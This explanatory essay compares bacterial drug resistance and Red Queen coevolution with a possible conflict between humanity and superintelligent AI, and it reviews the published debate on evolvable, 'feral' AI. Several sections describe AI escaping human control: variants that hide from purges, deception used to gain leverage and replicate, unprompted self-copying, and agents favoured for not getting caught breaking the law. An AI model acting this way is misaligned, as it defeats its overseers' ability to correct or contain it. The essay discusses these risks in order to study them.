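# Host-parasite arms races as a model of conflict between superintelligent AI and humanity

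## What a host-parasite arms race is and why it is compared with AI

A host-parasite arms race is a sequence of adaptations and counter-adaptations between two organisms, one of which (the parasite) lives on or in the other (the host) and harms it. Parasites here include disease-causing bacteria and viruses. These arms races matter in medicine and farming because germs and pests evolve resistance to drugs and pesticides. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), they also serve as a model of conflict between humanity and a hostile machine far more intelligent than any person. Some people find the comparison hopeful because bacteria have survived chemists' best efforts to kill them. Others worry that an AI that changed as it copied itself might be as hard to remove as a resistant germ.

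### Gonorrhoea and its drugs

The bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, *Neisseria gonorrhoeae* or the gonococcus, has one of the longest records of drug resistance. Doctors began treating it in the mid-1930s with sulfonamides, which bind to an enzyme the bacterium needs to make folate. Gonococci make occasional errors when they copy their DNA and also take up DNA from other cells, so any large population contains variants. Some variants had a mutation in *folP*, the gene for the enzyme that sulfonamides bind to. The review *Sexually Transmitted Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* explains that the drugs bound less tightly to the altered enzyme. In a treated patient, the drug stopped the ordinary cells from multiplying while the mutants kept dividing. Their offspring inherited the mutation and infected the patient's next partner, and no cell had to detect the drug or work out how it acted. By 1944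 many of the gonococci that doctors took from patients were resistant, according to a 2026 review of the bacterium's defences, *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*.

Doctors switched to penicillin, and the gonorrhoea bacteria again evolved resistance, though more slowly. Reports of penicillin-resistant strains go back to 1946, but penicillin remained the treatment of choice until the early 1980s, according to the Japanese study *Molecular epidemiological and antimicrobial-resistant mechanisms analysis of prolonged Neisseria gonorrhoeae collection*. Penicillin eventually failed because of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, with a gene for an enzyme that breaks penicillin down. Strains with this enzyme appeared in 1976 and spread quickly between countries. Fluoroquinolones such as ciprofloxacin replaced penicillin in the later 1980s, and resistance to ciprofloxacin was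 rising in Japan after 1992. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommend changing treatment once resistance to a drug passes five per cent, as *Cephalosporin Resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* notes.

A Danish institute kept freeze-dried gonococci from as early as 1928, which makes it possible to watch the process in the bacteria themselves. Golparian, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic evolution of Neisseria gonorrhoeae since the preantibiotic era (1928–2013)*, revived 191 of these samples, tested them against 18 drugs and sequenced their genomes. All 14 samples from before 1940 were fully susceptible to the four drugs below. The later decades look like this:

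| Decade | Samples | Penicillin: % fully susceptible | Tetracycline: % | Ciprofloxacin: % | Ceftriaxone: % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 41 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1950s | 37 | 91.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1960s | 27 | 55.6 | 81.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970s | 10 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1980s | 15 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 1990s | 14 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 85.7 | 100 |
| 2000–2013 | 33 | 6.1 | 15.2 | 30.3 | 100 |

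The samples are few, and the team chose the most recent ones partly for their resistance profiles, so the percentages do not measure how common resistance was among Danish patients. The timing is more informative, because resistance to each drug appears after doctors began to use it. The first *folP* mutation in the collection dates from 1946, the first tetracycline resistance mutation from 1963, and the first ciprofloxacin resistance mutation from 1997. The team detected only one known resistance gene or mutation from before the drugs arrived, a variant in a 1928 sample that may reduce the intake of several drugs through the cell's outer membrane. Such variants arise whether or not they are useful, and the drug then determines which ones multiply.

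Every Danish sample was susceptible to ceftriaxone. It is now the only drug that US guidelines recommend as a first choice for gonorrhoea, according to *Economic value of gonorrhea resistance testing in the United States* (2026), but it is starting to fail elsewhere. In *Antimicrobial resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* (October 2026), Wi reports ceftriaxone resistance in 53 of 260 samples from monitoring sites in Vietnam in 2023 and in 42 of 274 from Cambodia, but warns that these sites do not represent whole countries. US regulators have already approved two new replacements, gepotidacin and zoliflodacin, as Gesund.at's *Neue Antibiotika gegen Gonorrhoe* (2025) reported. The European regulator has accepted zoliflodacin for review, according to GARDP's *Zoliflodacin accepted for review by EMA as potential new gonorrhoea treatment* (2026).

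Neither side has won this arms race. Penicillin cured gonorrhoea for some forty years, and most cases are still curable. But the gonococcus has evolved resistance to every class of drug that doctors have used against it, and after nine decades of drug treatment the WHO still estimates more than 82 million new infections a year.

### Coevolution, arms races and the Red Queen

In natural selection, inherited traits that help organisms survive or reproduce become more common. Selection pressure is how much survival or reproduction depends on having a given trait. An altered *folP* gene made little difference to a gonococcus in 1930 but a great deal of difference in 1940. Coevolution occurs when two species each evolve in response to the other. In an arms race, each side's adaptation creates pressure for a counter-adaptation on the other side.

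By these definitions the gonorrhoea case is an arms race but hardly coevolution, because only the bacterium evolved. Treatment changed between 1936 and 2026 because chemists made new drugs, not because patients inherited better defences against the disease. The bacterium was the fast adapter, the side that is numerous, turns over quickly and changes by trying many variants. Medicine was the designed side, whose weapons are built deliberately and stay fixed until somebody builds new ones. The comparison with AI depends heavily on keeping these two roles separate from the question of which side is more intelligent.

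When both parties do evolve, an arms race is only one possible pattern. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, reserve the term for escalation along a single scale, such as a prey animal's toxin against its predator's tolerance, where each side does better by exceeding the other. In a second pattern, the parasite has to match its host as a key matches a lock, so selection favours whichever host types are currently rare. In a third, the host can evolve away from the parasite in several directions, and the parasite evolves after it. The same pair of opponents can shift from one pattern to another. In laboratory cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it, resistance and infectivity at first escalated together. As the drawbacks of resistance grew, escalation stopped, and different types of bacterium and virus kept replacing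 one another without either side becoming stronger overall. Arms races can also settle into a stable balance or end with the extinction of one party.

The best-known name for all this is the Red Queen, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country one must run merely to stay in the same place. The American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced it in 1973, and originally it had little to do with parasites. Van Valen had compiled the lifespans of some 25,000 groups of organisms, mostly from fossils, as Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* describes. If one plots the logarithm of the number of surviving groups against their age, the points tend to fall on a straight line. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes the pattern as

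N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) the number left after time t, and λ the chance that a species dies out per million years. The surprise is that λ does not depend on t. Half the species are gone after ln 2/λ million years, half of the remainder after the same interval again, and a species that has already lasted ten million years is no safer than a new one. (The rate does differ between groups. Early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones, according to the blog essay *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010).)

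Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are evolving too. Whatever one species gains, its competitors, predators and parasites lose. They then evolve in response, so on average no species gets ahead. Evolutionary geneticists later applied the Red Queen image to the narrower idea that parasites adapt to the most common host types, which gives hosts with rare combinations of genes an advantage and may explain why so many species reproduce sexually. The comparison with AI draws on this host-parasite version, although the term Red Queen now generally covers the broader idea that species must keep evolving just to hold their position against evolving enemies.

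Both versions have critics. Palaeontologists dispute the law of constant extinction, and *Reining in the Red Queen* (2013) used a simple three-species game to argue that continuous adaptation by all parties arises in only a small minority of possible outcomes. That objection is strongest against the Red Queen as a general law of nature and weaker against host-parasite races, which biologists have observed directly in ponds, fields and laboratory flasks. The original hypothesis also offers little comfort to anyone hoping to outlast an enemy, because it is a theory of why species that keep adapting still go extinct.

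### From bacteria to superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including strategy and science. The arguments here don't require it to be conscious or malicious in a human way. In the conflict considered here, such a system tries to disempower or kill humanity, and people resist. A common view is that the conflict would be short. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, draws on history to argue that when a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it usually rebuilds it to suit itself, and the earlier occupants lose any say in what happens there.

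The gonococcus seems to show that intelligence alone does not guarantee victory. It has no brain, makes no plans and knows no chemistry, yet it has held off the pharmaceutical companies that make drugs against it. The gap in intelligence between a bacterium and a pharmaceutical company is arguably wider than any that could open between people and machines.

The survival of the gonococcus despite antibiotics refutes the claim that the more intelligent side must always win, because one exception is enough. It does not refute the weaker claim that the more intelligent side usually wins, or show that humanity would be among the exceptions. The gonococcus also survives only as a population, through the descendants of a few resistant cells, after drugs have killed enormous numbers of the others, and it controls nothing beyond the tissues it infects. Most people would call it a defeat if humanity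 survived a conflict with a superintelligence on those terms.

Orgel's second rule, "Evolution is cleverer than you are," sums up this inference. Leslie Orgel (1927–2007) was a British chemist who studied the origin of life. Dunitz and Joyce (2013), in *Leslie E. Orgel*, trace the rule to experiments like one that Orgel published in 1970 with the biologist Sol Spiegelman and others. The team repeatedly copied a virus's RNA in a test tube containing ethidium bromide, a chemical that interferes with copying. At first the RNA could not replicate at 60 micromolar ethidium bromide. After repeated rounds of copying and selection, its descendants replicated readily at 100 micromolar and needed the chemical to replicate at their best. The RNA had evolved resistance, as gonorrhoea did, even though it was not a living cell.

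Dunitz and Joyce take the rule to mean that the turns evolution takes are hard to predict and harder to outwit. The word "cleverer" is a joke, because evolution is a blind search through a very large number of variants, most of which fail. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, jokingly credited the rule to Orgel, according to the Salk Institute's *Salk Chemical Evolution Scientist Leslie Orgel Dies* (2007). People mostly quote the rule in arguments about the past, to answer those who cannot imagine how some organ evolved and conclude that it did not. Using the rule to forecast who wins a war requires a stronger claim than that.

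The rule also leaves open which side would benefit from evolution. In the hopeful inference, humanity is the bacterium and the AI is the chemist. Boudry reverses these roles in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He argues that pests and bacteria become harder to destroy because the survivors breed, and that the same could be true of AI systems that evolve. *Superintelligence is cancer* instead compares the AI to a tumour in the body of humanity.

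### How to test the analogy

The same facts about bacteria can support opposite forecasts, so resemblance alone can't show which forecast is right. It is more useful to list the features that produced the result in biology, then ask whether each would be present in a conflict with a superintelligence, and on which side.

Any real case has many features, and it is easy to misjudge which ones explain the outcome. It helps to compare the case with one that ended differently, and the obvious choice is smallpox, the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated. The smallpox virus was as mindless as the gonococcus, also infected only humans, and faced the same intelligent opponent. Those shared features therefore cannot by themselves explain why the gonococcus has survived. One plausible explanation is that the gonococcus could easily evolve drug resistance through mutations and borrowed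 genes, whereas the smallpox virus never evolved a way past the vaccine.

Penicillin was the same sort of molecule in 1976 as in 1946, and it attacked the same part of the cell, so the gonococcus had thirty years to evolve resistance to it. If a superintelligence would also rely on weapons that stay fixed for long periods, this part of the analogy favours the people resisting it. If it could revise its weapons in days, the analogy fails here, and we can infer little from the bacteria about how humanity would fare.

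In *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, a report for the research group AI Impacts, Stewart (2023) asks what Fleming's early warning about antibiotic resistance can teach people who worry about AI. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that misuse would breed resistant bacteria. Antibiotic resistance and AI risk were both new problems that called for prediction and prevention years before the harm, but people trying to prevent resistance got more reliable feedback. Stewart compares two efforts at foresight and does not liken humanity to a germ, so the relevant features differ from those in a host-parasite comparison.

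Who would prevail depends on the features that have kept parasites going against better-equipped opponents or let hosts survive parasites. Population size and generation time come first, because they determine how many variants a side can try and how soon it can try the next ones. Learning can provide some of the same adaptation without genetic change. Foresight also matters, particularly the ability to predict what the opponent will do. People and a superintelligence would both have it, but the gonococcus has none. The diversity of a population affects whether a single weapon can destroy all of it. The last feature is dependence, since a parasite that kills off its hosts has nowhere left to live. A superintelligence might or might not need people in that way.

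## Which side humanity is on: three assignments of the roles

Some people cast humanity as the germ and AI as the chemist, others cast AI as the parasite, and one essay casts it as a tumour. The arguments for these roles differ.

### Humanity as the germ

In the most hopeful version, humanity is the fast adapter and the AI is the designed side. People survive whatever the AI builds against them, much as the gonococcus survived penicillin. Few named authors seem to have defended this view at length, and it circulates mainly in comments and short posts. One of the clearest statements comes from a reader of The Argument, an online magazine, commenting on a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky often cites horses, whose numbers people largely control. The reader answered with *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito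 that carries malaria. People would gladly wipe it out but are nowhere near doing so, and rats, pigeons and poison ivy persist too. Greater intelligence gives control over some species and not others, so anyone who expects humanity to lose has to explain why people would be like the horse and not the mosquito.

Another reader replied that gaps in intelligence between people are too small to show what a large gap can do, and imagined millions of digital Einsteins thinking millions of times faster than a human. One answer was that planning well is different from getting one's way, as Einstein's dealings with politics suggest.

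The mosquito's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because people have never made an all-out attempt to exterminate it. The reader who raised the example concedes that extinction would take drastic and specific measures. A superintelligence that set out to kill everyone would presumably be willing to take them.

A better argument compares humanity to bacteria exposed to a drug. A drug that kills 99.9 per cent of a billion bacteria leaves a million, and many of those survive because the drug works badly on them. Humanity is also numerous. According to an article in Scientific American, a pathogen with a death rate of 99.99 per cent would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Humanity could therefore survive an attack that failed in only a few places. People there might survive without understanding the weapon, because they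 happened to live somewhere remote or had already tried something that turned out to work. Other survivors could then copy them.

The same article describes a way round this defence. Someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone, and AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening. The comparison with bacteria also assumes that survivors have time to recover before the next attack, but people recover far more slowly than bacteria.

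*Hunting Superintelligence*, from the newsletter The Fight to Spread Life, gives a different reason to think the less intelligent side can win. Larvae of *Epomis* beetles have at most a million neurons, yet they ambush and eat frogs, which have about fifteen million. The newsletter argues that a short encounter in a confined place leaves the prey no time to use its intelligence, whereas a long one favours the more intelligent animal. If that is right, it is a reason to disable a dangerous AI quickly, for instance by cutting off its power. It offers little support for trying to outlast one in an arms race, which is a long encounter.

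Casting humanity as the germ can also lead to a gloomy conclusion if the host has a treatment that works. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, TeddyW compares people living under a far more capable AI to the microbes in a human gut. People feed their gut microbes and benefit from them, but when an infection threatens their lives they take a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which kills many harmless bacteria along with the dangerous ones. An AI might treat humanity the same way if a small group of people attacked it.

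### AI as the parasite

The opposite assignment of roles is much older and has more academic support. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace the idea to him, although they think most early versions wrongly assumed that evolution always leads towards greater perfection.

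The modern argument comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. He argues that natural selection may come to dominate the development of AI and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By selfish he means only that a system spreads its own information at the expense of others. A parasite can be selfish in this sense without intending harm. The lancet liver fluke, which infects cattle, takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow both.

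Hendrycks argues that selection can act on AI because AI meets three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems already differ in their abilities and could differ in their goals. New versions reuse code, data and training methods from old ones, so they resemble their predecessors even without biological reproduction. Firms copy the systems that do well and drop the rest.

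Nothing in these conditions refers to genes, and neither does the Price equation, the central formula for how a trait changes as a population evolves. In one standard form it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

where z is the value of the trait in each individual, w is the number of copies that individual leaves, and Δz is the average difference between those copies and the original. A bar marks an average over the population. The first term is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is any change that happens during copying, whether by accident or on purpose.

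Suppose half of all AI agents follow the rule "never break the law" and half follow a looser rule, "don't get caught breaking the law". Hendrycks compares these two rules and expects agents with the looser one to do better because they have more options. If users replace each strict agent with one new copy and each loose agent with three, the share of loose agents rises from 50 to 75 per cent in one round. This can happen even if no user wants an AI that breaks the law, as long as users prefer the agents that get more done.

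Hendrycks expects the rounds to be short. Several generations of AI could pass in a few minutes, and millions within one human lifetime. In this version AI, like the gonococcus, is the fast-evolving parasite, and humanity is the slow host.

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the argument in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They write about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that copy themselves with heritable variation and so undergo natural selection. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, includes systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can all evolve. They consider evolvability a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, because a parasite need not be clever to do harm. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it alters the behaviour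 of mammals in ways that help it spread. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an AI need not be hostile to do harm either. People and AI systems draw on the same resources, so an AI that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert some that people need to live.

Evolution of this kind requires copying, inheritance, variation and selection, and present AI has all of these to some degree. But *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a Brighter Side of News article about the paper, reports that AI systems cannot yet maintain themselves without people, and that the rules under which companies deploy them still prevent open-ended evolution.

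Much of the paper relies on a distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which variants to copy. Developers already work this way when they have a program write many versions of a prompt, test them all and keep the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, is a more advanced case. It chooses an agent from its archive, uses a language model to produce a modified version, and tests the result. Its agents even improve at modifying agents. But people set the tests, as Boudry points out, and an agent that does badly on them seldom produces a successor.

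In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the tests, and whatever copies itself most effectively spreads. More than thirty years ago, Tom Ray built a small world of this kind called Tierra, in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites, which skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and new parasites exploited the first ones. Ray had programmed none of these strategies. Tierra shows that parasitism and arms races can arise in software, but not how likely modern AI is to end up in such a setting, because Tierra ran in isolation and its programs competed only for the computer's resources.

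Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think even breeders could lose control. Farmers have selected cattle for milk and crops for larger fruit, and neither trait helps an organism escape the farmer. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might well help an AI escape its developers.

They also expect evolvable AI to adapt faster than any organism, because it could inherit acquired traits. A tennis player's children do not inherit her backhand, but an AI system can store what it has learned in a form that its successors receive. Developers already save useful changes in adapters, small add-on files that alter how a model behaves, and they merge the parameters of separate models to combine their strengths. An AI could also work out which ability it lacked, find code for it and build it in. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* likens this to bacteria that copy resistance genes from other lineages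 instead of waiting for the right mutation, which is how the gonococcus acquired its most effective defence against penicillin. Bacteria cannot deliberately search for the genes they need. An evolvable AI could be as numerous as bacteria and also plan ahead as a chemist does, which makes the pessimist reading so strong here.

### Why imperfect control can backfire

Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect attempts to contain evolvable AI to select for AI that evades containment. For example, a purge might delete 99 per cent of the ordinary copies of a runaway program but only half the copies of a rare variant that hides better. If the variant starts as one copy in 10,000 and the survivors multiply after each purge, it will make up about one in 200 copies after the first purge, one in five after the second and more than nine in ten after the third.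 Later purges would each remove only about half the population. A purge that deleted every copy would leave nothing to evolve, which is why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

The numbers are invented, and the result holds only if some variant can hide and pass that ability on. Smallpox had no such variant, and people eradicated it even though vaccination never reached everybody. Imperfect control is dangerous when the opponent can find a way around it. An AI that could write and borrow code would probably have more ways to do this than a virus with a small genome.

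### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore produce selfish machines. Dogs meet the conditions too. Over many generations, people have killed dogs that attacked humans or stopped those dogs from breeding, and most dogs are friendly as a result. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, explains that an animal counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction and as feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. AI is thoroughly domesticated, because companies decide which models to develop and release, and they retrain or withdraw models that misbehave.

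The two philosophers also question how Darwinian the development of AI is. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who rates evolving populations on several scales instead of asking only whether natural selection is present. In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, variation is blind, changes are small and offspring inherit traits only from their parents. AI development is far from these cases because engineers make large, planned changes and copy ideas freely from their competitors.

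This objection concerns the second term of the Price equation. In the example of the strict and loose agents, selection raised the loose share from 50 to 75 per cent. If developers then retrained a third of the loose copies to follow the strict rule, the share would fall back to 50 per cent, cancelling the effect of selection. Hendrycks's argument holds only if developers are unable or unwilling to make such corrections, and he thinks competition will make them unwilling.

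Boudry replies that competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete fiercely for passengers who want to arrive safely, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Governments in an arms race want powerful weapons, but even the most aggressive has no use for one that turns on its owner. The airline example works because everybody can see a crash. It is less reassuring about a flaw that stays hidden until an AI is in wide use, because customers cannot reject a product for a fault they have not noticed.

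Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat borrowed code and planned changes as reasons why AI could evolve so fast, while Boudry and Friederich treat them as reasons why natural selection would weaken. Both may be right, since planning makes change faster as well as less Darwinian. Whether it also makes change safer depends on who is planning. Human engineers do most of the planning now, but Boudry and Friederich allow that self-improving AI may later take it over. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a halfway stage in which people, like breeders, decide which AI systems receive computing resources, while the systems themselves determine what their descendants will be like.

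In their April paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had already answered the comparison with domestication by arguing that no single breeder is in charge of AI. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, so many users now select among AI systems. Boudry thinks this makes AI more like medieval crops, which thousands of farmers bred in different directions without any central programme. A criminal who breeds an AI for fraud would do harm, he argues, but the AI would still serve a human purpose. He also denies that greater ability makes a machine harder to control, because chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters and have not become so.

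The crops are a fair answer to the claim that many breeders amount to an ecosystem, but the chess programs are a poor guide to general-purpose AI. A chess program can only choose moves on a board, and getting better at that gives it no means of copying itself or misleading its owner. Developers want agents that can write software, use the internet and get past obstacles, and those abilities would also help an agent escape.

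### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry took his criticism to PNAS in a letter entitled *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that the uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but thought its nearness had been "overstated". In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They cited the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Their argument supports regulation whatever the odds, but gives no reason to think that the danger is near.

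Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it "phenotypically", by how it behaves, much as a dog breeder judges a puppy without reading its genes. Such tests easily miss rare failures. If a system failed disastrously once in a million uses, a developer who tested it ten thousand times would have about a one per cent chance of seeing the failure, and could go on breeding from the system in good faith. They add that an AI could use deception to gain leverage over people, and use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry's case for domestication depends on breeders being able to recognise bad systems, and he does not fully answer this objection. He does argue, in his essay on the April paper, that much apparent deception by language models is storytelling, because a model that people place in a story about a rogue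 AI will continue the story.

Müller and colleagues reply to the question of how near the danger is by saying that current AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

The two sides also disagreed about the April paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the coronavirus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in bats and other animals for a very long time, whereas people have bred AI for its entire history. Müller and colleagues accept this difference but say they meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases reach people, and that governments could have restricted those routes.

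A second letter to PNAS suggests how to tell which side is right about a given system. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators look for five properties:

- the system can start new copies of itself
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next
- it has some means of varying them
- rewards, market success or survival favour some variants over others
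- it has access to outside resources such as browsers, cloud computing or robots

An AI with all five properties could become a lineage, and a breeder would have reason to worry about losing control of it. Neither selfishness nor intelligence is on the list. People could still choose which copies of such a system to keep, so an assessor would also need to ask who controls the selection.

### A stalemate with feral AI

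Boudry's optimism does not depend on AI staying domesticated forever. He thinks some systems will probably go feral sooner or later, by accident or because someone deliberately releases them. He also accepts the argument about containment and expects feral AI to be very hard to eliminate completely. He therefore grants nearly everything the pessimists need for their case, in which AI is the fast-evolving parasite and humanity is the host.

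He nevertheless expects humanity to survive, because he thinks the most likely outcome is a lasting stalemate like the one between antibiotics and bacteria. His main example is the computer virus. A new virus may spread quickly at first, and some viruses change their own code to avoid detection, but security companies update their defences long before every computer is infected. This has gone on for decades without a global catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, and he expects well-behaved AI to help people hunt feral AI. The exception would be an AI that improved so fast that it won before anyone could respond, which he finds very implausible.

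Decades of computer viruses are encouraging evidence about software that copies itself, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Human programmers wrote both the viruses and the defences, so neither side was far more intelligent than the other. Most computer viruses also do not evolve by themselves, and Boudry and Friederich themselves list them as a marginal case of evolution because they have no source of mutation. The gonococcus is a better example of a stalemate with something that evolves, but it lacks the foresight a feral superintelligence would have.

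The well-behaved AI may matter more to Boudry's forecast than the record of past viruses. If it can revise defences as fast as feral AI revises its attacks, humanity is no longer a slow host with fixed defences. People would then depend on their own AI staying loyal while it fought an enemy much like itself. A reader of Boudry's essay offers some hope with the example of feral dogs, which keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors and still wag their tails and lick people more readily than they bite. AI that escaped might likewise keep some of its training. How long it did so would depend on how strongly its new surroundings favoured other behaviour.

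Boudry and his opponents agree on who the parasite would be but forecast different outcomes. They disagree about how fast a feral AI could improve and whether people would have comparable AI on their side, and assigning the roles of host and parasite doesn't answer either question.

### AI as a tumour

The 2026 essay that compares a superintelligence to a tumour begins with a fable. The bacteria of a biofilm, a slimy layer in which different cells depend on one another, hear rumours of a "super-cell". Such a cell would ignore the growth limits and programmed death that restrain ordinary cells, so it could gather more food and divide without end. Any group that refused to produce super-cells would lose to one that did. The bacteria's experts conclude that ordinary cells are finished.

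Yet the living world does not consist of super-cells. Ordinary cells joined together into bodies, which find and destroy many of the cells that break the rules, and bodies have achieved far more than any giant cell could. The essay concludes that people should compare a superintelligence with the whole of civilisation, not with a single person, because a tumour faces a whole body, not a single cell. It also argues that people would gain more from improving how they cooperate than from building a machine they could not control.

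In this version, unlike the other two, the threat begins inside the host. A tumour consists of the body's own cells and grows by misusing abilities the body already has. Civilisation would likewise be fighting something it had built, trained and connected to its own systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar comparison when they discuss borrowed code, according to The Brighter Side of News. Cancer reactivates developmental programmes in the patient's genome, and an AI could do something similar with software that people wrote.

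A reader objected in the comments that cancer loses because it outgrows its food supply, as Malthus argued populations do, and not because normal cells defeat it. A tumour that nothing stops will grow until it kills the body that feeds it, and then it dies too. Someone replied that this was true, but that healthy bodies constantly catch abnormal cells before they multiply, and doctors often treat tumours successfully after the body's defences have failed.

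The objection seems right about advanced tumours, and the reply seems right about early ones. Together they support looking for a dangerous AI early and stopping it while it is small. They give less reason to hope that an AI that has already spread could be defeated. If such an AI later collapsed because it had destroyed the economy that supplied its chips and electricity, that would not help its victims.

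The essay also does not discuss how bodies evolved to suppress tumours well. Over hundreds of millions of years, enormous numbers of animals with weak defences died young and left fewer offspring than animals with better ones. Humanity has a single global civilisation, so it would have to get its defences right without this trial and error. However, it has foresight, which evolution lacked, and can study the danger before the first serious case.

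### Which side has which advantage

The three versions differ most in how much one side depends on the other. A chemist does not need gonococci, but a parasitic AI would at first need people to run the power stations and replace broken machines, which gives people some influence over which AI systems survive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which selection can favour AI that helps people even when helping slows its own reproduction. This is because systems built on the same technology may all fail together, and people may then choose to restore the ones that had benefited them. Helpful AI can lose this advantage as AI becomes able to manage without people, or as AI systems become so numerous that human support is spread too thinly among them.

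The table shows which side each version favours on dependence and four other features. The entries describe the comparison as its supporters draw it, and a real superintelligence might not fit them.

| Feature | Humanity as germ, AI as chemist | AI as parasite, humanity as host | AI as tumour, civilisation as body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Humanity: billions of people against one or a few designers | AI: it can copy itself cheaply | Humanity at first, then AI if nothing stops its growth |
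| Speed | Humanity, if people can adapt before the AI changes its weapons | AI: a generation may take minutes | AI: it ignores the limits that restrain everything else |
| Foresight | AI: it designs its weapons deliberately | Humanity if AI evolves blindly; both sides if AI plans its own changes | Humanity: it can look for the danger early and plan a treatment |
| Diversity | Humanity: a weapon that kills most people may fail against some | AI: some variants may evade any given control | Humanity: it has many specialised parts that work together |
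| Dependence | AI: a chemist can do without germs | Humanity, for as long as AI needs people | Humanity in part: a tumour needs the body but may still kill it |

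## What puts one side ahead in a biological arms race

Several things can make a population evolve quickly, and the side that breeds faster in a biological arms race does not always lead. Biologists still usually expect parasites to lead their hosts, because most parasites have larger populations and shorter generations. People who compare AI with parasites use the same reasoning when they predict that AI would win because it could copy itself in minutes. Some optimists also use it when they count on the number of people.

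### What makes a population evolve quickly

Selection can only spread variants that already exist, and a larger population is more likely to contain a useful one. If one bacterium in ten million has a particular mutation, a population of a billion contains about a hundred mutants, while a population of a million probably contains none. A higher mutation rate also produces more variants, including more harmful ones. Chance also has less effect on large populations. In a small population, a few accidental deaths can eliminate a useful trait, and a harmful one can spread to every member by chance.

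How fast a population evolves depends on its generation time and on the strength of selection, which determines how much the population changes each generation. Suppose one individual in a million has a useful mutation. If the mutants leave twice as many offspring as the others, they will make up half the population after about 20 generations. If they leave only one per cent more, this will take about 1,400 generations. The population under weak selection would need generations about seventy times shorter to change at the same speed.

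Finally, migration brings in variants that arose elsewhere, so a local population does not have to wait for its own mutations.

Parasites do not always have all these advantages. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) compares three well-studied pairs. A mildew that infects the meadow plant ribwort plantain has a generation time of 7 to 12 days, against three months for the plant. Viruses that infect bacteria on horse chestnut leaves also reproduce faster than their hosts. But the water flea *Daphnia dentifera* produces a new generation in a week, while the yeast that kills it needs 10 to 20 days. The fleas also differ genetically in how easily they catch the yeast, whereas biologists have found no genetic differences in the yeast's ability to infect them. Selection can therefore make the fleas more resistant,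 but it has no known variation in the yeast's infectivity to act on.

### A model of two evolving opponents

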